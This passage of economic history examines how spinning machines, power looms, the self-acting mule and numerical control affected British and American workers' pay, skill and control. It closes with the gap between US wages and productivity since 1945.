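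Spinners measured yarn in hanks of 840 yards and graded its fineness by the number of hanks in a pound. The misleading figures are for yarn of 80 hanks to the pound, while Lancashire's ordinary yarn had about 16. Maw and colleagues estimate that a hand spinner made about 8 hanks of ordinary yarn a day. At that rate, 100 pounds (1,600 hanks) took 200 days, or 2,400 hours if she worked 12 hours a day. With a 16-spindle jenny, it took about 750 hours.

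They also used 1,465 newspaper advertisements for second-hand and new machinery to trace how the machines grew. The table gives their estimates of average output. The later machines generally made finer yarn, so the comparison with the hand wheel understates the improvement.

| Machine | Spindles per machine | Hanks per worker per day | Multiple of hand wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand wheel, 1760s | 1 | 8 | 1 |
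| Jenny, 1770s | 16 | 26 | 3 |
| Water-frame, 1770s | 48 | 51 | 6 |
| Hand mule, 1770s | 48 | 40 | 5 |
| Jenny, 1790s | 93 | 74 | 9 |
| Water-frame, 1790s | 69 | 92 | 12 |
| Hand mule, 1790s | 169 | 141 | 18 |
| Power-assisted mule, early 1830s | 298 | 828 | 103 |

The famous inventions multiplied a spinner's output by between three and six, and half a century of small improvements then multiplied output in mule spinning by a further factor of about twenty. These figures are estimates from scattered records, though the pattern is clear enough. *Reassessing Productivity and Technological Change in British Cotton Spinning*, a conference paper that uses the accounts of fourteen firms, describes the productivity of spinning firms as still poorly quantified.

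### Whether the jenny could have lasted

The jenny, used in cottages, and the water-frame, used in factories, often made different threads for the same cloth. Cloth needs strong warp threads, which the loom holds tight, and softer weft threads, which the weaver passes across them. The water-frame made warp, while the jenny could make only weft. In 1788 Patrick Colquhoun, a lobbyist for part of the cotton trade, estimated that there were about 20,000 jennies and that three-quarters of them made weft for cloth with water-frame warps. He probably exaggerated the total, but many cottage spinners clearly depended on the mills to supply the warp.

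The jenny therefore does not qualify as an alternative to the water-frame. The alternative for spinning warp was the small, hand-turned water-frame that Arkwright's partnership refused to license. The jenny competed instead with larger jennies and, later, the mule.

Cotton workers understood early that larger jennies threatened them. When they rioted against machinery in 1779, they destroyed big machines in workshops but spared jennies with 24 spindles or fewer. They had reason to defend the small ones. A magistrate arguing in favour of machinery wrote in 1780 that a good jenny spinner could earn as much as a weaver, or more, whereas a wife at a spinning wheel had earned comparatively little.

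Larger jennies were already displacing the small ones used in workers' homes. Arkwright estimated in 1784 that two-thirds of jennies were in homes, but that the other third were so much larger that they had 60 to 70 per cent of the spindles. A jenny with 50 or 60 spindles was at least 13 feet wide, while the house where Hargreaves is supposed to have invented the machine measured only about 18 feet by 19. Court records show how fast home spinning disappeared. In the early 1780s, more than 80 per cent of the Lancashire weavers convicted or charged over stolen materials had received raw cotton to spin themselves. That share fell below 5 per cent by 1800 and was zero after 1804.

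Cost seems to have driven the home jenny out of cotton spinning. By the 1790s a worker on an average jenny made almost three times as much yarn as one on a 16-spindle machine, so a family with a small jenny had to accept about a third of the pay for a day's work or lose the trade. Path dependence is a weaker objection here than usual, because manufacturers kept improving the jenny, mainly by adding spindles, which made it too big for a cottage. Jennies lasted much longer in the woollen industry, but in cotton the home jenny was an alternative for only about twenty years.

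A law against large jennies might have preserved the small ones for longer. British yarn would then have cost more, and foreign manufacturers using large jennies could have undercut it. The French government promoted the jenny from the 1770s and could have promoted the bigger version just as easily.

### The women who spun by hand

Even a cottage jenny would have destroyed most hand spinning. If one woman with a jenny can do the work of three at the wheel, the other two need new work unless people buy three times as much yarn. Cotton sales grew far more than that. But most hand spinners worked with wool or flax, and machines reached those fibres later, without as large an increase in demand.

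In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, Schneider estimates that hand spinning employed about 700,000 people in Britain around 1770, or 8 per cent of the population. Nearly all were women and children. His working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), estimates that spinning employed up to a fifth of all women and children. Textile factories never came close to replacing these jobs. In 1851, less than 1 per cent of the population worked in factory jobs that the new technologies had directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

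Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so Schneider compared what observers wrote about women's work at different dates. The agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and reported spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief published questionnaire replies from 1,563 parishes. Women had little or irregular work in 34 per cent of the parishes and none in 14 per cent.

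He then looked only at places that appear in both sources. Around 1770 women could find work in all of them, though it was reported as scarce or irregular in one, and they were spinning in more than 40 per cent. By the 1830s there were no reports of spinning in any of these places, and women had little or irregular work in half of them. Spinning had filled the months when farms needed few hands, so its loss often left women who still had some work idle for long seasons.

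It is harder to show that spinning machines caused all of this. Population had grown quickly and women's farm work had declined, so rural women might have been short of work in 1834 even if hand spinning had survived. Young's notes are also hard to compare with the parishes' answers, because he was a traveller recording what he saw and they were responding to a questionnaire about poverty. Still, several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it, and no other women's trade of that size had disappeared.

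A different spinning machine could hardly have prevented the loss. The gain in output was so large that any competitive design would have eliminated most of the jobs, and hand spinners lived all over the country while cotton mills clustered in a few districts. A government could have changed the help these women received. A 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers, which Schneider thinks may be the earliest proposal for an automation tax.

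### Why handloom weavers' pay collapsed

Weavers at first gained from the cheap yarn, and the number of cotton handloom weavers rose from about 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. Some accounts put their best earnings at 40 shillings for a four-day week, while a parliamentary committee reported an average of nearly 27 shillings for 1797 to 1804.

By 1806 the figure was 20 shillings, or 240 pence, and almost every cotton weaver in Britain still used a handloom. Edmund Cartwright had patented the power loom in 1785, but it was not yet good enough to matter, so it cannot explain the first part of the fall.

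The power loom also explains little of the next part of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. In 1813 there were about 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers, and the machines of the previous decade had been hardly faster than a handloom. Acemoglu and Johnson put average pay across the cotton industry at 150 pence in 1815, which implies roughly 165 pence for handloom weavers. More than half of the fall between 1806 and 1820 had therefore happened by then. Even in 1820, if each of the 14,150 power looms wove three times as much as a handloom, they would have made only about 15 per cent of the cloth.

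The speed of the decline also does not match the spread of power looms. Weavers' money pay fell by 59 per cent between 1806 and 1820, when there were few power looms, and by another 24 per cent in the 1820s, when mills installed tens of thousands of them.

Easy entry better explains the early decline, since the high pay of the 1790s attracted thousands of newcomers, including former spinners. The number of weavers kept rising after pay began to fall, reaching 240,000 in 1820. Weavers also responded to lower prices by working longer, and by the 1830s many were at the loom for 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. Longer hours made sense for each family, but together the families put more cloth on the market, which pushed the price down again.

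Weavers' pay fell well below what cotton factories paid, because weavers had few other jobs open to them. The factories employed about 126,000 people in 1820, and most of their early workers were women and children. The entry of new weavers alone should have stopped lowering pay once weaving paid no better than other work.

War made matters worse for weavers, who depended heavily on foreign buyers. Cotton goods grew from 6 per cent of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42 per cent in 1814–16. From 1806 Napoleon tried to close continental Europe to British goods, and the United States restricted trade from the end of 1807 and fought Britain from 1812 to 1815. After the war, many soldiers and sailors came home to look for work. These events account well for particular bad years, but they cannot explain the whole decline in weavers' pay, because the industry was growing through much of the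 war. Cotton's share of British output rose from 4 or 5 per cent in 1805–07 to 7 or 8 per cent in 1811–13, while weavers' pay was falling.

The power loom mattered most after 1820, when it removed any chance that handloom weavers would recover. By the middle of the decade it could weave seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and one boy could mind two power looms. Growing demand for cloth had made handloom weavers prosperous in the 1790s, but now the mills met that demand. About 250,000 people were still weaving cotton by hand in 1834.

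### Whether a better loom would have helped

Inventors did improve the handloom. In the first years of the nineteenth century, the Stockport manufacturer William Radcliffe introduced a version, later called the dandy loom, that wound up the finished cloth automatically so the weaver could keep weaving. The machine worked, and it augmented the weaver's labor. But if every weaver had used one and produced 50 percent more cloth, merchants would have cut the price per piece until weavers earned about what they had before, because anyone could join the trade.

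Weavers petitioned for a legal minimum wage, which the House of Commons refused in 1808. In 1814 Parliament repealed the old law that restricted many trades to people who had served an apprenticeship. A minimum wage could have protected the weavers who kept their work, but merchants would have employed fewer weavers.

A minimum wage might also have brought the power loom sooner. Allen argues in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* that the weavers' high earnings during the boom made it worthwhile to develop a machine to replace them. If he is right, a law that kept their pay high would have had the same effect. The weavers' best hope was probably for fewer people to enter the trade in the 1790s, which neither a better loom nor a minimum wage introduced in 1808 could have achieved.

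### The self-acting mule

Mule spinners were in a much stronger position. By the early 1830s a typical spinner ran a pair of mules with about 600 spindles between them. Steam or water power drove the carriage outwards, but the spinner had to push it back himself while guiding the yarn evenly onto the spindles, which took strength and practice. He hired and paid children, called piecers, to join broken threads. Maw and colleagues calculate that a man spinning medium yarn earned about 35 shillings a week and paid about a quarter of it to his helpers, leaving him 26. A handloom weaver earned little more than 6 shillings a week at about the same time.

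Spinners could stop a whole mill by striking, because the other workers had nothing to do without yarn. During a strike around Stalybridge and Hyde in 1824–25, a group of employers asked Richard Roberts, a Manchester engineer, to make the mule work by itself. He patented a self-acting mule in 1825 and a much better one in 1830. It drove the carriage in both directions and controlled the winding, so in principle the employer needed only someone to watch it and some children to join threads. Ure and Marx both regarded this machine as a weapon against strikes.

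Employers clearly had a choice of design, because they already had a mule that worked. Cost did not settle the choice immediately. Self-actors spread first in mills that made coarse yarn, while fine spinners kept the older mule for decades. Whether the new machine met the remaining condition, that it changed who gained, seems to depend on where employers used it.

In Lancashire, the self-acting mule changed the organization of spinning very little. The men who ran self-actors, now called minders, still hired and supervised their own piecers, and they built one of the strongest unions in the country. By the late nineteenth century, they and their employers were bargaining over detailed lists that fixed the price of each kind of work. In New England, the owners kept much more control. Many spinners from Lancashire tried to build the same kind of union in Fall River, Massachusetts, but the mill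 owners defeated their strikes in the 1870s and refused to hire known activists. Overseers ran the spinning rooms, and the union that survived was much weaker than Lancashire's.

### Why Lancashire's spinners kept their place

The economic historian William Lazonick explains the difference through relations between workers and employers. In *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique* (1981) and an earlier article on the self-actor, he argues that Lancashire employers kept the minders partly because they supervised the piecers at no extra cost to the firm. A minder had reason to do this because he earned more when his piecers worked harder. Some employers later tried and failed to break up the arrangement, with support from piecers who were tired of waiting for a minder's job.

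On this account, the machine removed much of the minder's skill but not his role as a manager. Mary Freifeld doubted that it had removed the skill, arguing in a 1986 article that the "self-acting" mule was never fully automatic and that someone still had to maintain it and adjust it as the yarn built up. She used this continuing need for skill to explain why employers did not hire women, who would have been cheaper. According to the summary of her case in Huberman's *Industrial Relations and the Industrial Revolution* (1991), women had stopped passing spinning skills from one generation to the next. Isaac Cohen's work suggests how that happened. As mules got longer, spinners sometimes needed help pushing the carriage, so they preferred boys as piecers, and fewer girls learned the trade.

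Freifeld and Lazonick differ on why the minders survived, and the American evidence helps a little in deciding between them. New England's mule spinners were also well-paid men, as Freifeld's argument would lead us to expect if the machine needed skill everywhere. But skill cannot easily explain why they lost control over the work while the minders kept it, since both ran much the same machine. Lazonick's account of that difference is more convincing.

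Huberman's own evidence comes from the books of McConnel & Kennedy, a large Manchester firm, between 1810 and 1840. He found that the firm struggled to get more work out of its spinners, who would not raise their output unless they shared in the gains. The firm eventually accepted stable piece rates, which a Manchester price list set down in 1829. Output per worker then rose from about 507 hanks a week in 1825 to 608 in 1838. Because the rate per hank was stable, spinners could work harder without fearing that the firm would cut it.

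McConnel & Kennedy made fine yarn, so these records mostly describe spinners on the older mules. They show that some Lancashire spinners had won a say over pay and effort before the self-actor reached them, but they cannot show how workers dealt with the new machine.

This history is central to Cohen's comparison of the two countries, *American Management and British Labor* (1990). Lancashire's spinners had controlled their helpers and their pace since mules were powered by hand, and the self-actor had to fit into those existing customs. Many New England mills had started with salaried overseers and young women on simpler machines, so managers there had less worker control to take away. If Cohen is right, a machine designed to weaken a group of workers did them less harm where they had organized before it arrived.

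### What the comparison can show

Minders in Lancashire and New England ended up in quite different positions even though both worked with the self-acting mule. The machine did not settle the spinners' position by itself, and employers who bought it did not automatically get the control they wanted. Because the technology was so similar, this is unusually direct support for the view that power and institutions matter.

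Massachusetts mule spinners had less control than Oldham minders but earned more. Lazonick's figures show that their hourly pay was 32 per cent higher in 1891 and 44 per cent higher in 1897. American employers generally paid more because labour was scarcer, and higher American prices may have cancelled part of the advantage. Even so, the comparison does not show that the stronger union won the higher wage.

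Not everyone in a Lancashire spinning room gained from the union. The same figures imply that a minder earned about twice as much an hour as his senior helper, the "big piecer", who was often a grown man able to do the minder's job. The arrangement protected some workers partly at the expense of others. Many spinners also physically punished their piecers, an average of 48 per cent in a survey of nineteen fine-spinning firms that Huberman cites.

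Procter and Toms (2000), in *Growth, Profits and Technological Choice*, doubt that even the minders' union was as powerful as it looked. After a long lockout, employers and unions agreed in 1893 that wages could change only once a year and by at most 5 per cent. Profits rose strongly from 1896 to 1914, while cotton workers' real wages grew more slowly than those of workers in other industries. Employers could also get round the price lists by buying cheaper cotton. Its threads broke more often, so spinners had to work harder for the same piece rate.

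Differences in cotton and machinery further complicate the comparison. New England replaced many of its mules with ring frames, which spun continuously like the water-frame and which women could run. The possibility that employers would switch to rings weakened American mule spinners more than Lancashire's minders. Procter and Toms argue that British employers had little reason to switch because they were making good money from mules, so the union may not have been what kept rings out. Lazonick finds that rings saved labour costs in both countries, but that this saving explains hardly any of the difference in how fast they spread.

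Ownership differed as well. Oldham built some sixty new mills between 1873 and 1875, and working-class investors held about three-quarters of the shares in 1873. About one person in five in the town owned mill shares. Owning shares could have let workers gain from machines regardless of how the machines affected wages, but few workers owned shares in the mill where they worked. When William Gladstone, the future prime minister, visited Oldham's Sun Mill in 1867, only 4 of its 1,000 shareholders worked there. Many workers sold their shares in the slumps that followed and relied on the union instead.

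Comparing spinners with handloom weavers avoids some of these problems, because both groups lived in Lancashire under the same laws and very few of them could vote. In the early 1830s, spinners took home about four times as much as weavers. Anyone could set up a handloom, but a new spinner needed a place at a pair of mules and usually had to learn as another spinner's piecer. The mule also made a spinner about a hundred times as productive as a woman at a spinning wheel, while the handloom had changed little. Control over entry and a better machine both favoured the spinners, and their effects are hard to separate. But hand spinners' daughters, who joined threads on the same mules, rarely got the chance to run one.

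## Numerical control: a machine tool design and its rejected rival

After the Second World War, American engineers developed two ways to automate the machines that cut metal. Record-playback machines repeated the movements of a skilled machinist, while numerically controlled machines followed instructions that a programmer had worked out from a drawing. Numerical control took over the industry and record-playback almost disappeared. The historian David Noble argued that this happened largely because managers and the military preferred a machine that took decisions away from machinists. He made the case in the essay *Social choice in machine design* (1979) and at greater length in the book *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984). He drew on interviews with engineers who had built record-playback machines and could explain why their companies gave them up.

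### Getting a machinist's skill onto tape

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, and a milling machine moves a spinning cutter across the metal. In 1945 a machinist ran both with cranks and levers, and judged the cut by sight, sound and touch. Factories used these machines mainly for small batches, so an automatic version had to switch easily from one part to the next. Engineers solved this by storing the instructions for each part on a tape. They had already learned to control motors precisely from wartime gun-aiming systems, but getting the machinist's knowledge onto the tape was harder.

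With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while a recorder stored the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing the tape back made copies of the part. With numerical control, the programmer described the part mathematically, calculated the cutter's path and broke it into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions.

Even a simple shape took a lot of calculation. Suppose a part has a rounded corner with a radius of 100 millimetres and the cutter has a radius of 10. The centre of the cutter must follow an arc with a radius of 110. If the machine moves only in short straight lines, a line that spans an angle θ strays from the arc by up to

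110 × (1 − cos(θ/2)) millimetres

Each line can span no more than about 2.4 degrees if the cut is to stay within 0.025 millimetres (about a thousandth of an inch) of the true curve, so a quarter-circle takes 37 separate moves. A machinist could cut the same corner by guiding a stylus around a template, and the recorder would store the movement without any calculation.

Noble compares record-playback to later player pianos, whose rolls reproduced a pianist's performance. Kurt Vonnegut, who worked as a publicist at General Electric, based his novel *Player Piano* on the company's record-playback lathe.

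### How the Air Force created a market

Two young engineers at General Electric, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, demonstrated that lathe in 1947. It could repeat a machinist's movements to within a thousandth of an inch, about as accurately as the template-following machines then on sale. Holmes's team showed it to machine tool builders and the aircraft industry, but hardly anyone wanted to buy it.

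Numerical control began with John Parsons, whose Michigan firm made helicopter rotor blades. He was using a computer to calculate where to drill holes along the edge of a template, and he realized that a computer could also position the drill. The Air Force gave him a contract in 1949. He passed most of the research to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952.

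Noble estimates that the military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, but at first only one machine tool builder was interested enough to invest its own money. In 1955 promoters of numerical control persuaded the Air Force to stockpile numerically controlled machines instead of ones that followed templates. The Air Force also paid to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of the new machines in its contractors' factories. With sales guaranteed, toolmakers quickly entered the market, and the industry's research spending in 1957 was eight times what it had been in 1951.

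Military needs also shaped the software. In 1956 Douglas Ross, an MIT engineer, proposed a general programming language called APT (Automatically Programmed Tools), which could describe cuts along up to five axes. The Air Force liked it because different firms could use the same programs on different machines. But APT needed a large computer, and its first programmers were professional mathematicians. Many aircraft plants already had simpler languages that suited them better. Their senior managers imposed APT anyway, because they wanted Air Force contracts that covered their costs and added a profit. Noble argues that this held back simpler languages for a decade and kept smaller firms out of government work.

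The Air Force's influence is well documented. Noble's larger argument also requires that a rival design existed, that it was about as good, and that managers rejected it to take control from machinists.

### What record-playback could do

At least three versions of the rival design existed. General Electric had its lathe, and the Canadian inventor Eric Leaver demonstrated a very similar system in 1947. The Gisholt company of Wisconsin built three prototypes of another, on which machinists could record a program away from the machine by pressing buttons and turning dials. Gisholt took several orders but never delivered a machine. Record-playback was the standard method in industrial robots for many years, but few factories used it to cut metal, so nobody can compare the two designs over years of ordinary production.

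Numerical control was more promising than record-playback for aircraft work, although the publisher's summary of Noble's *Forces of Production* calls the competing methods "equally promising". A five-axis machine moves its cutter in three directions and tilts it in two, and a machinist cannot coordinate all five motions by hand. ASME's *VAULT // 1958* (1958) explains that missiles and supersonic aircraft needed maximum strength at minimum weight, and that milling their parts did much to speed the adoption of computer control. Noble concedes in his essay that neither record-playback nor manual methods could do the Air Force's four- and five-axis work.

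Most metalworking was much simpler. Noble estimates that a human machinist could do more than 90 per cent of it. David Gossard, an engineer who later designed a similar system, estimated that about 80 per cent of numerical control work outside aerospace needed no more than two axes of continuous movement and a third that the program could set.

General Electric's machine had faults even at simple work. Its motors introduced errors during both recording and playback, so an error of a thousandth of an inch at each stage could add up to two thousandths. The engineers had trouble stopping and restarting a recording, and could not yet play a tape faster than they had recorded it. Making a tape also tied up a production machine. Holmes and his colleagues had ideas for fixing several of these problems, but the company had already spent heavily and did not pay for the work. A comparison in 1955 would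 therefore have been between numerical control, which had millions of dollars of research behind it, and a design that General Electric had left unfinished.

At least one official saw this happening. Thomas Edwards, the first Air Force monitor of the MIT project, argued in 1951 that recording movements would be a much cheaper way to control most machine tools. He suggested making the recordings on a small office machine, which would have left the production machines free. The Air Force had already invested in MIT's digital methods, and Edwards eventually left in frustration.

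Better evidence on cost comes from Japan. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) describes how Japanese toolmakers developed cheaper numerical control in the 1960s with government support. American machines used sensors to check the cutter's position, while the Japanese machines left out the sensors and relied on the cutter moving correctly. The Japanese machines were too imprecise for aircraft at first but good enough for many other industries. By 1975 Japan had overtaken the United States as the largest producer of computerized lathes.

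So American firms could have had a cheaper form of numerical control. But the Japanese success also counts against record-playback, because Japanese toolmakers were designing for ordinary factories and still chose numerical control. That may be partly because American research had already improved it. Record-playback was probably good enough for a lot of simple work in the 1950s, but the claim that it was as good as numerical control overall is unproven.

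### Why managers turned it down

Several General Electric engineers told Noble that control over production was a reason for choosing numerical control over record-playback. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications, said that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds, cuts and output. Numerical control gave that power to management, he said, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" A marketing manager remembered a visitor who wanted the machine to do what he said, not what he did.

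The company had recently lost a bitter strike. Thousands of workers at its Schenectady plant walked out over pay in January 1946, and the company settled in March. Machinists had done much to organize the workers' union. Strikes and stoppages over layoffs and pressure to work faster continued for years.

But General Electric started its record-playback project in the same year as that strike. Its managers encouraged the project and evidently did not think it favored the union. Holmes's superior, Harry Palmer, described the machine as a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", which would let the company hire less skilled people for the rest of the work. Record-playback would have protected the skill of the people who made the tapes, but not necessarily anyone else's. If one machinist's recording could run ten lathes, the other nine might lose their jobs or take a pay cut.

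The only evidence on how record-playback affected pay is thin. It comes from Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress, who found six such machines in use in 1968. Their operators still controlled the job and earned the same rates as on conventional machines. He doubted this would last, because most firms wanted to move decisions into the planning office.

General Electric also had commercial reasons to drop record-playback. It sold controls to toolmakers, who had little interest in making their own machines obsolete, and it did not advertise to the small workshops that might have wanted the design. Palmer recalled that the company stopped promoting record-playback after accepting a multimillion-dollar order for numerical control equipment. Other firms gave it up during a recession or a change of owner. The engineers' recollections are consistent, but they were recorded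 about thirty years after the events. Military money could also have produced the same outcome even if no manager had cared about control.

In a 1984 interview with the Multinational Monitor, Noble also cited a study which found that direct labour made up about 10 per cent of production costs in metalworking, while 80 per cent of engineering effort went into reducing it. Halving the labour bill would cut production costs by only 5 per cent, so managers may well have wanted something besides lower labour costs. They could also have hoped to get more output from expensive machines.

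His best evidence that managers would pay for control comes from Ford. Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor at the company's Dearborn tool and die shop, thought Ford's computer language for numerical control was too slow and expensive. In the late 1960s he spent a few hours teaching two machinists a simpler way to write tapes, and compared their work with the programming office's on three typical parts. The machinists' method cost a fifth as much and took a quarter of the time. The savings mattered because Ford often made a tape to cut a single part, so it could not spread the programming cost over a batch.

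The shop used Kuhn's method for about a year and a half. Then, before contract talks, the United Auto Workers insisted that its members keep the programming work. Ford refused and ordered Kuhn to return to the office system. In 1972 Kuhn tried a method closer to record-playback, tracing a model with a measuring probe. He prepared a tape for a window part in ten minutes, while the office method could take days, but Ford dropped the probe method too.

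Noble relies on Kuhn for this story, and Kuhn had reason to favour his own inventions. If Kuhn was right, managers gave up a cheaper method to keep work away from the union. But the machinists in his first experiment were programming numerically controlled machines. They lost that work because Ford no longer allowed them to write the tapes, and they could have kept it without a different machine.

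Some of Noble's critics shared his politics. The labour historian David Brody agreed with him about the importance of workers' control but, in a review in *Science*, called his approach dogmatic. One of Brody's objections, according to the obituary *David F. Noble* (2011) in *Technology and Culture*, was the gap between what the military wanted and what corporations wanted. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but thought that Noble neglected chronology and economic explanations. Both criticisms seem fair. The Air Force wanted difficult aircraft parts and a common programming language, and could have wanted them whether or not machinists went on strike.

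### Machinists who wrote the programs

In December 1984, *The New York Review of Books* printed a letter from B. Kuttner, who ran a computer company serving the tool and die trade. The letter responded to the journalist James Fallows's review of Noble's book and to an earlier article by Noble. Kuttner argued that the typical user of numerical control was a small workshop, not an aircraft company. Such shops made batches of perhaps 50 to 2,000 parts, too many for hand work and too few to justify a special machine. He had never seen one adopt the technology successfully without an experienced machinist in charge. The machinist planned the cuts as well as running the machine, which Kuttner called "the opposite of deskilling".

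Fallows agreed that the machines could make small shops more flexible but disputed Kuttner's claim that about 90 per cent of them were in small workshops. A 1983 survey by the trade magazine *American Machinist* found that 60 per cent were in plants with more than a hundred employees, though the smallest plants' share was growing. Kuttner seems to have been wrong about the typical user, but his account of small shops is still plausible. It suggests that numerical control took programming away from machinists mainly in firms large enough to have a separate programming office.

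Even in large plants, managers got less control than they had hoped. Noble built on Harry Braverman's deskilling thesis but criticized him for tending to assume that machines worked as managers intended. On the shop floor, tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so someone had to watch the cut and correct it. One operator of these machines told Noble that "all you can do automatically on them is produce scrap." Many firms first put unskilled people on the machines but soon had to upgrade the job.

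Operators also kept some control over the pace. The machines had a dial for adjusting the programmed speed, and in some plants Noble found the dials set uniformly at 70 or 80 per cent. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 per cent of the intended speed, so that with the dial at 70 per cent they still ran at 91 per cent of it. Others locked the dials, which made it hard to produce usable parts.

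### Norway and Manchester

By the late 1970s, small computers on the machines had made it much easier to edit a program on the shop floor. Noble compared how this equipment was used in two factories of about the same size that both made aircraft parts and turbines. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could edit programs, and managers often locked the controls. If a program failed on the night shift, the machine could stand idle until morning.

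At the state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators routinely changed the programs. They could reorder the cuts or restructure the whole program for safety, quality or convenience. When they were satisfied, they produced a corrected tape, and a programmer approved it for the factory's library. Specialists still wrote most of the programs for complex aircraft parts. One told Noble that he didn't mind the changes, because the operator had to make the part and usually knew best.

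The Norwegian operators owed this partly to their union. In 1971 the Iron and Metalworkers' Union hired the Norwegian Computing Center, a government-run institute, to study new technology without the employers' involvement. The researchers and shop stewards wrote textbooks for members, and the union created the post of "data shop steward" to examine new systems before managers installed them. Part of the job was to look for features that would let managers monitor individual workers, which new systems regularly had. The union and employers then signed local and national "data agreements" that gave the union a right to take part in decisions about technology.

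As with the Lancashire and New England spinners, workers using similar machines had different amounts of control. Kongsberg was unusual even in Norway, with a powerful local union in a close-knit working-class town. The Norwegian operators had more control over their work but did not necessarily receive a larger share of the income.

Noble did not think a better design would be enough. In the preface to the 2011 edition of his book, he wrote that alternative technologies reflect changes in social relations rather than cause them. That puts him closer to the view that power decides who gains than his reputation as a critic of machine design might suggest.

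The control engineer Howard Rosenbrock started from the design instead. In the 1980s he led a project at UMIST, a technical university in Manchester, to develop a computer-controlled lathe that would keep the operator's skill in use, which he described in *Designing human-centred technology* (1989). A European project applied the same principle to a whole system for firms making small and medium-sized batches. Its engineers installed a prototype at user sites and ran it alongside conventional automation. The results appear in CORDIS, the European Union's research database.

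These projects support the claim that engineers could design for skilled operators once small computers were available. They do not show that the resulting machines could compete on price, or that anyone could have built them in 1950. Other engineers and unions made similar attempts in these years, but few of their designs reached the market.

### Jobs, productivity and unions after 1970

Boustan and colleagues measured what computerized machine tools did to American workers once they spread widely. Records of which industries had bought the tools exist for only a few years, so the researchers estimated each industry's exposure from the kinds of machines it had used in 1958:

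exposure = sum over tool types of (tool's share of the industry's machines in 1958 × computerized share of exports of that tool)

For example, suppose 90 per cent of exported lathes and 30 per cent of exported grinding machines are computerized. An industry with 60 per cent lathes and 40 per cent grinding machines has an exposure of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30, or 66 per cent. An industry with the opposite mix has an exposure of 54 per cent. The researchers used exports from Japan, Germany and Italy because changes in those countries' tools were less likely to result from conditions in American factories.

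A difference of ten percentage points, roughly the gap between the aircraft and car industries in 1990, was associated with about 9 per cent more output per worker and 11 per cent fewer production workers. Employment of people with no more than a high school education fell by 14 to 21 per cent, while employment of college graduates rose by nearly a fifth. The labour share fell by 1.6 points, but this result disappears with controls for imports or for changes in the make-up of the workforce. The industry results come from only seven industries, so the exact figures are uncertain.

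The effect on total employment is less clear. *Automation After the Assembly Line*, the 2022 version of the study, reported an increase. The 2024 revision shows a small fall that could be due to chance. In the journal version, Boustan and colleagues (2025) emphasize the loss of production jobs.

Many workers found other jobs nearby. Across 722 local labour markets, the places most exposed to the new tools lost metalworking jobs between 1970 and 2000, but gained enough jobs in other industries that overall employment hardly changed. Some workers also went back to college. About 5 per cent of the metalworkers without degrees in the sample were enrolled, and a ten-point rise in exposure raised that share by 2.5 percentage points.

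With ten points more exposure, non-union employment fell by about 15 per cent, while union employment showed no clear change. Boustan and colleagues cannot tell whether unionized firms adopted the tools more slowly or adopted them and kept their workers. They suspect the second, because American unions often accepted new machines in return for job protection. For example, when General Motors planned to re-equip its plant in Linden, New Jersey, in 1984, the union negotiated buyouts and job guarantees instead of opposing the new machines.

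These workers gained some protection from a design that, according to Noble, managers had chosen partly to weaken them. But their unions were strong when the machines arrived. About 45 per cent of American metalworkers belonged to a union in the early 1970s. That share had fallen to about 10 per cent by 2010, when industrial robots were spreading.

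## American wages since 1945: automation or weaker labour institutions

The share of American employees who belong to a union has fallen from about a third in the mid-1950s to about a tenth now. Over the same decades, employers computerized their offices and put robots into car plants. Ordinary workers' pay at first rose with output, then fell far behind it. Economists disagree about how much of that gap is due to automation and how much to weaker unions and labour laws.

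### Two periods

Output per hour and median family income both roughly doubled between 1947 and 1973. Levy and Temin (2007), in *Inequality and Institutions in 20th Century America*, contrast this with 1980 to 2005, when output per hour rose by 67 per cent but the median full-time worker's pay, including fringe benefits, rose by only 19 per cent. For many workers without a college degree, pay did not rise after inflation. The top 1 per cent of tax filers increased their share of personal income from 8.2 to 17.4 per cent.

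Levy and Temin divide the median full-time worker's pay by average output per worker. The ratio held fairly steady until the late 1970s, then fell from 0.60 in 1980 to 0.43 in 2005. They call it a "bargaining power index", but it would also fall if machines had made the median worker less valuable without changing anyone's bargaining position.

The wages of men with only a bachelor's degree began to fall behind productivity in the early 1970s, several years before those of men who had stopped at high school. Women with bachelor's degrees were the only large group whose wages kept up throughout. Education helped people earn more, but it did not guarantee that men's wages would keep pace with productivity.

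### How wide the gap is

The gap between pay and productivity looks much smaller if one uses average pay instead of median pay. With everything in the same prices,

median pay ÷ output per hour = (median pay ÷ mean pay) × (mean pay ÷ output per hour)

The first fraction on the right falls when pay becomes more unequal, and the second is the labour share. Suppose five workers each earn $20 an hour and one of them gets a raise to $70. The mean rises from $20 to $30, but the median stays at $20. The economist Martin Feldstein found in *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?* (2008) that mean pay had grown almost as fast as output per hour since 1970. So most of the gap between median pay and output per hour came from growing inequality among employees, including highly paid executives, and less from a shift of income to owners of capital.

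Measured growth in real pay also depends on which prices are used, as it did in Crafts's figures for Britain. American consumer prices have risen faster than the prices of output as a whole, partly because output includes computers and other equipment that became much cheaper. If money wages rise from 100 to 270 while consumer prices multiply by 2.4 and output prices by 2.2, real pay rises by 12.5 per cent using consumer prices and 23 per cent using output prices. Levy and Temin used output prices for both pay and productivity, so this difference does not explain the gap they found between the two.

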